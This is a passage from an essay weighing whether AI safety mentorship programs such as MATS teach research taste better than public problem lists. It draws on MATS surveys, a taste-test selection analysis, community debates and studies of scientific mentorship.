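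He wants beginners who get a problem from a mentor to predict the mentor's answer and reasoning before they ask a question. When the prediction is wrong, they should find out what the mentor knew or considered that they didn't. Then they should restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they are missing.

Suppose a fellow wants to know how a language model recalls phone numbers and has time for one experiment this week. They could record the model's internal activity while it produces ten different numbers, or check whether it still produces them when the surrounding text changes. The fellow guesses that the mentor will prefer the recordings because they yield more data.

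The mentor prefers the check because, if the model produces a number only after the exact sentence it saw in training, it is reciting a passage, and the recordings would be evidence about the wrong question. The fellow restates this as a rule to do the quick experiment first. The mentor replies that the check should come first even if it took all week, because nobody could interpret the recordings without it. The fellow can use the corrected rule on other projects.

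A fellow who tried to predict the mentor's answer on three decisions at each weekly meeting would have about 36 examples by the end of a 12-week program, while someone working alone might learn from only three choices of problem a year. This comparison overstates the advantage of having a mentor, because most of the 36 examples would be about experiments, where people working alone also get quick feedback. The mentor's answers are also only opinions, so a fellow who learns to predict them perfectly has learned the mentor's mistakes along with the rest of the mentor's taste.

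### How much of this depends on the list

A program like MATS can give newcomers a filtered set of problems, the reasons behind them and continuing feedback. A public list by the same researcher can supply the problems and the reasons, as Nanda's 200 problems did, but not the feedback. Readers could test their taste by guessing which problems he starred and then checking, but they would have nobody to ask why a guess was wrong.

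Newcomers can do a similar exercise with published papers. Nanda suggests predicting a paper's methods and results before reading them, but warns that papers are a biased sample because failed projects often go unpublished.

Almost all of his argument for mentors is therefore about feedback. Predicting and paraphrasing would work just as well if a fellow brought a problem from a public list and the mentor agreed to discuss it. As a list of problems, the MATS website may even be worse than Nanda's old series, because most stream descriptions don't include a specific problem.

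Kidd has argued that training a researcher often requires apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer", or passing on things that are hard to write down. If he is right, longer explanations on a public list would help only up to a point, though they would take far fewer resources than mentoring.

A mentor-posted list does have one advantage as a list, which is that mentors lose their own time on a bad entry. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that time spent on an additional fellow would have been taken from their own projects. The author of a public list loses little if an entry is dull. Mentors therefore have more reason to filter carefully, but they also have a reason to favor problems that help their own research over ones that would teach a newcomer more.

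### What fellows say they gained

MATS asked fellows to rate themselves out of 10 on four qualities at the start and end of the same program. Their average self-rating rose by 1.35 points for research taste, 1.93 for understanding of the main alignment agendas, 1.53 for technical skill, and 1.25 for understanding of how their work could reduce AI risk.

For taste, a 5 meant that fellows could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction. An 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions on their own. The average gain was a little under half that gap, which would be impressive for ten weeks if the ratings were accurate. However, the question was mainly about changing course during a project and had little to do with choosing the problem.

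Fellows' research taste rose less than their knowledge of the field, as one would expect if Nanda is right that taste is slow to learn. But each question had its own scale, so a point on one may not equal a point on another. Fellows also attended seminars and weekly discussion groups, where they could easily learn about other people's agendas.

It is hard to say how much of the 1.35 came from mentors. Ten weeks of full-time research would probably improve most people's taste even without a mentor, and 24% of the fellows said they might otherwise have spent the winter on independent alignment research with no mentor. Mentors also rated their fellows' taste, at 7.2 on average, but only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show a change.

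Fellows' experiences of mentorship varied a lot. One thought they would have done far less valuable research without their mentor's advice on directions. Another had two mentors, one of whom just wanted code, while the other left the direction so open that the fellow mostly worked alone. Mentors most commonly shaped a project with the fellow, but some assigned a topic or offered a list of possibilities. MATS didn't report whether taste improved more under one arrangement than another.

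### Whether mentors select for taste

In summer 2026, many streams in the Empirical track used a research-taste test, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, from the unsigned collection of analyses of MATS's selection, has results for 393 people.

| Test result | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
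| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%.

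This is a weak prediction. In *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, from the same unsigned collection, ranked applicants average 54.2 points and unranked ones 50.4. A quarter of the ranked applicants scored below 49.9, just under the unranked average.

For the same people, MATS's main application score, which covers research skills, technical ability and soft skills, did no better, with an AUC of 0.62. Its correlation with the taste test was only 0.03. MATS had already used the main score to screen these applicants, and such screening tends to shrink correlations, but 0.03 is still very low. The test apparently measures something that the main score does not. That could be research taste, although someone who judges a written scenario well might still choose a poor problem.

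Mentors also appear to have seen the test results. They ranked only three of the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI, even though those applicants had high scores. The test may therefore predict rankings partly because mentors relied on it. Either way, the link between scores and rankings is evidence only of what mentors look for in applicants, not of what fellows learn from them. If mentors do admit people who already have good taste, some of the good judgment that fellows show later is a selection effect.

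The question of whether programs should select for taste came up in a 2025 discussion on LessWrong. Replying to a critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, Kidd said that most of the technical mentors the critic respected cared mainly about applicants' ability to do research and thought applicants could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

The critic agreed that people can often learn taste on the job, but objected to recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk, the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Mentors can teach fellows to choose better experiments, but it may be much harder to teach them to care about reducing that risk.

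A MATS mentor in the discussion partly disagreed with both of them. This mentor was not convinced that concern about existential risk was the right thing to select for, and preferred people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had struck the mentor as shallow. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced little except some blog posts, but the mentor believed it had led to deeper thinking later. For the latest cohort, the mentor had chosen fellows who seemed happy to do the same.

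Fellows have a strong incentive to finish a project rather than spend three months thinking, because a finished project helps their careers more. One applicant who was new to AI found it very hard to find a mentor with room for someone who just wanted to think. Most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses. Readers of a public list, by contrast, can spend as long as they like on a question or ignore the list altogether.

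Kidd thought mentors might soon value strategic knowledge more, as AI takes over some of the work of fellows who are mainly good at running experiments. If so, taste would matter more to newcomers than it did when Nanda wrote his list.

### Mentors with poor taste

Nanda concedes that many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste, or taste that doesn't suit the field. This is a serious problem for his argument, because a beginner who learns from a mentor's bad judgments will pick up the same mistakes and find them hard to notice.

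MATS tries to deal with this by choosing its mentors carefully. Kidd said in 2025 that MATS had accepted 27% of prospective mentors for its next program, compared with all of them in summer 2022. SPAR and AI Safety Camp accept people with much less experience, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

Careful selection helps only if the selectors can recognize good taste, and experts disagree about who has it. The Lightcone critic thought most MATS mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. Another critic complained that MATS had replaced mentors working on the real problems with ones working on easy but useless problems. The second critic later called the comment a bit cruel and said MATS supports good research overall, but didn't withdraw the criticism of its priorities.

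A mentor like this could still be worth having. Someone who has run hundreds of experiments has probably learned to design good ones, even if they choose problems poorly. Mentors may teach fellows the parts of taste that can be learned quickly, but very little about which problems matter.

Newcomers would also benefit from a second opinion. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, measuring success by how many PhD students each went on to supervise. Scientists who had several supervisors did better than those who had one. Having supervisors with very different expertise made a student more likely to supervise many people later, but also more likely to supervise nobody. A newcomer can compare several public lists for free, while most fellows depend heavily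 on one mentor for three months.

Some critics doubt that a few months with a mentor is long enough for anyone to absorb good judgment. In 2023, *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which uses an earlier name for MATS, objected to the idea that researchers learn philosophy of science and research strategy from their advisers by "osmosis". How much they learn this way depends on how good the adviser is, and MATS fellows have much less time for it than university students, who have several years. The letter called for MATS to teach these subjects directly in seminars.

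MATS replied that it already ran workshops on research strategy and offered individual support, and the author accepted that MATS was doing most of what the letter proposed. If seminars can teach much of this judgment, good written material probably could too, which would strengthen the case for public lists whose authors explain their reasoning at length.

### Deference to mentors

A fellow who spends the summer predicting a mentor's answers may stop questioning them. Kidd responded to this worry on behalf of MATS in May 2023, saying that the program told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor thinks without simply accepting the conclusions. MATS encouraged fellows to own their projects and required them to write a plan explaining which danger they were addressing and how their work would help. Fellows heard speakers with opposing views and spent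 far more time with each other than with their mentors. Several had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

These measures sound sensible, but Kidd gave no evidence that they worked. Fellows also need their mentor's endorsement to get the extension. MATS has acknowledged that fellows sometimes hide problems from mentors because mentors evaluate them, and fellows may be just as reluctant to tell a mentor that the whole project is misguided.

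One reader of Kidd's post thought newcomers were relying too heavily on other inexperienced people to develop their taste, and that this was a worse problem than deference. The reader thought learning from experts should be the default, at least at first. This makes sense for someone who can't yet tell a good reason from a bad one. It also means that spending time with peers, one of Kidd's remedies for deference, could spread poor judgment.

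Deference could also narrow the whole field. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about 60 fellows, while the field had roughly 500 technical AI safety researchers, and MATS recognized that its choice of mentors might unintentionally steer the field. Interpretability featured in 52% of the fellows' final presentations, and MATS decided to support fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors in the next round. A popular public list can also draw many people to the same research topics, but its author doesn't decide who gets funding.

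A fellow whose mentor supplies the problem gets little practice at choosing one, even if the fellow questions everything. A commenter on an earlier MATS report pointed out that fellows might produce excellent work because their mentor gave them ready-made projects, without learning to come up with ideas or choose between them. Nanda accepts this drawback at first, because he wants beginners to learn the skills that are quicker to pick up before they practice generating ideas.

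In reply to comments on that report, MATS said that some mentors cared less about results and encouraged fellows to change direction often so that they would develop better taste. By the next program, fellows seemed to focus more on publishable projects. This probably helped them find jobs, but it would have given them fewer chances to practice choosing research directions.

### Mentors and protégés in science

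The best evidence that mentors pass on something like research taste comes from outside AI safety. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors attract good students, which makes it hard to tell whether the mentor made any difference. The researchers therefore grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including field, citations and number of students. Each group included one mentor who would later win a scientific prize, which nobody knew at the time.

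Protégés of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize. The figure fell to 2.1 once the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the protégé's own citations and coauthors. Ma and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference comes from tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and tends to pass between people informally. It can include how to choose a problem and frame a question, both of which are part of research taste.

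They didn't measure tacit knowledge, though, and other explanations are possible. Some talented students may have recognized an exceptional mentor years before a prize committee did. A mentor who wins a major prize may also be able to bring former students to the attention of people who award prizes.

Protégés did best when they moved away from their mentor's topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, in *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), that protégés who copy their mentors still do well, but those who apply the same skills to a new topic do even better. But independent people may be more likely both to change topics and to win prizes. The finding covers whole careers, so it doesn't count against taking a first problem from a mentor, though it does suggest that newcomers shouldn't keep working through their mentor's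 list for years.

By contrast, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that life scientists whose publications resembled their mentors' were more likely to stay in academia and train students of their own. The two results are compatible, because keeping an academic job is much easier than winning a major prize. Working on a topic close to a mentor's may help someone get established but hold them back later.

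The benefits of a good mentor may also take a long time to appear. For about the first ten years after graduation, protégés of the future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the others, but they later pulled ahead. MATS began in late 2021, so if AI safety follows the same pattern, its alumni's early publications could be a misleading measure of how much taste they learned.

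All the protégés in the study had a mentor, so the results can't show how people with a mentor compare with people who have only a list. The protégés also had years of doctoral supervision rather than 12 weeks. Uzzi believes that people pass on tacit knowledge most fully in person, although Ma and colleagues didn't compare remote and in-person mentors. If he is right, SPAR and AI Safety Camp are at a disadvantage because they are remote, while most MATS fellows at least work in an office with other researchers.
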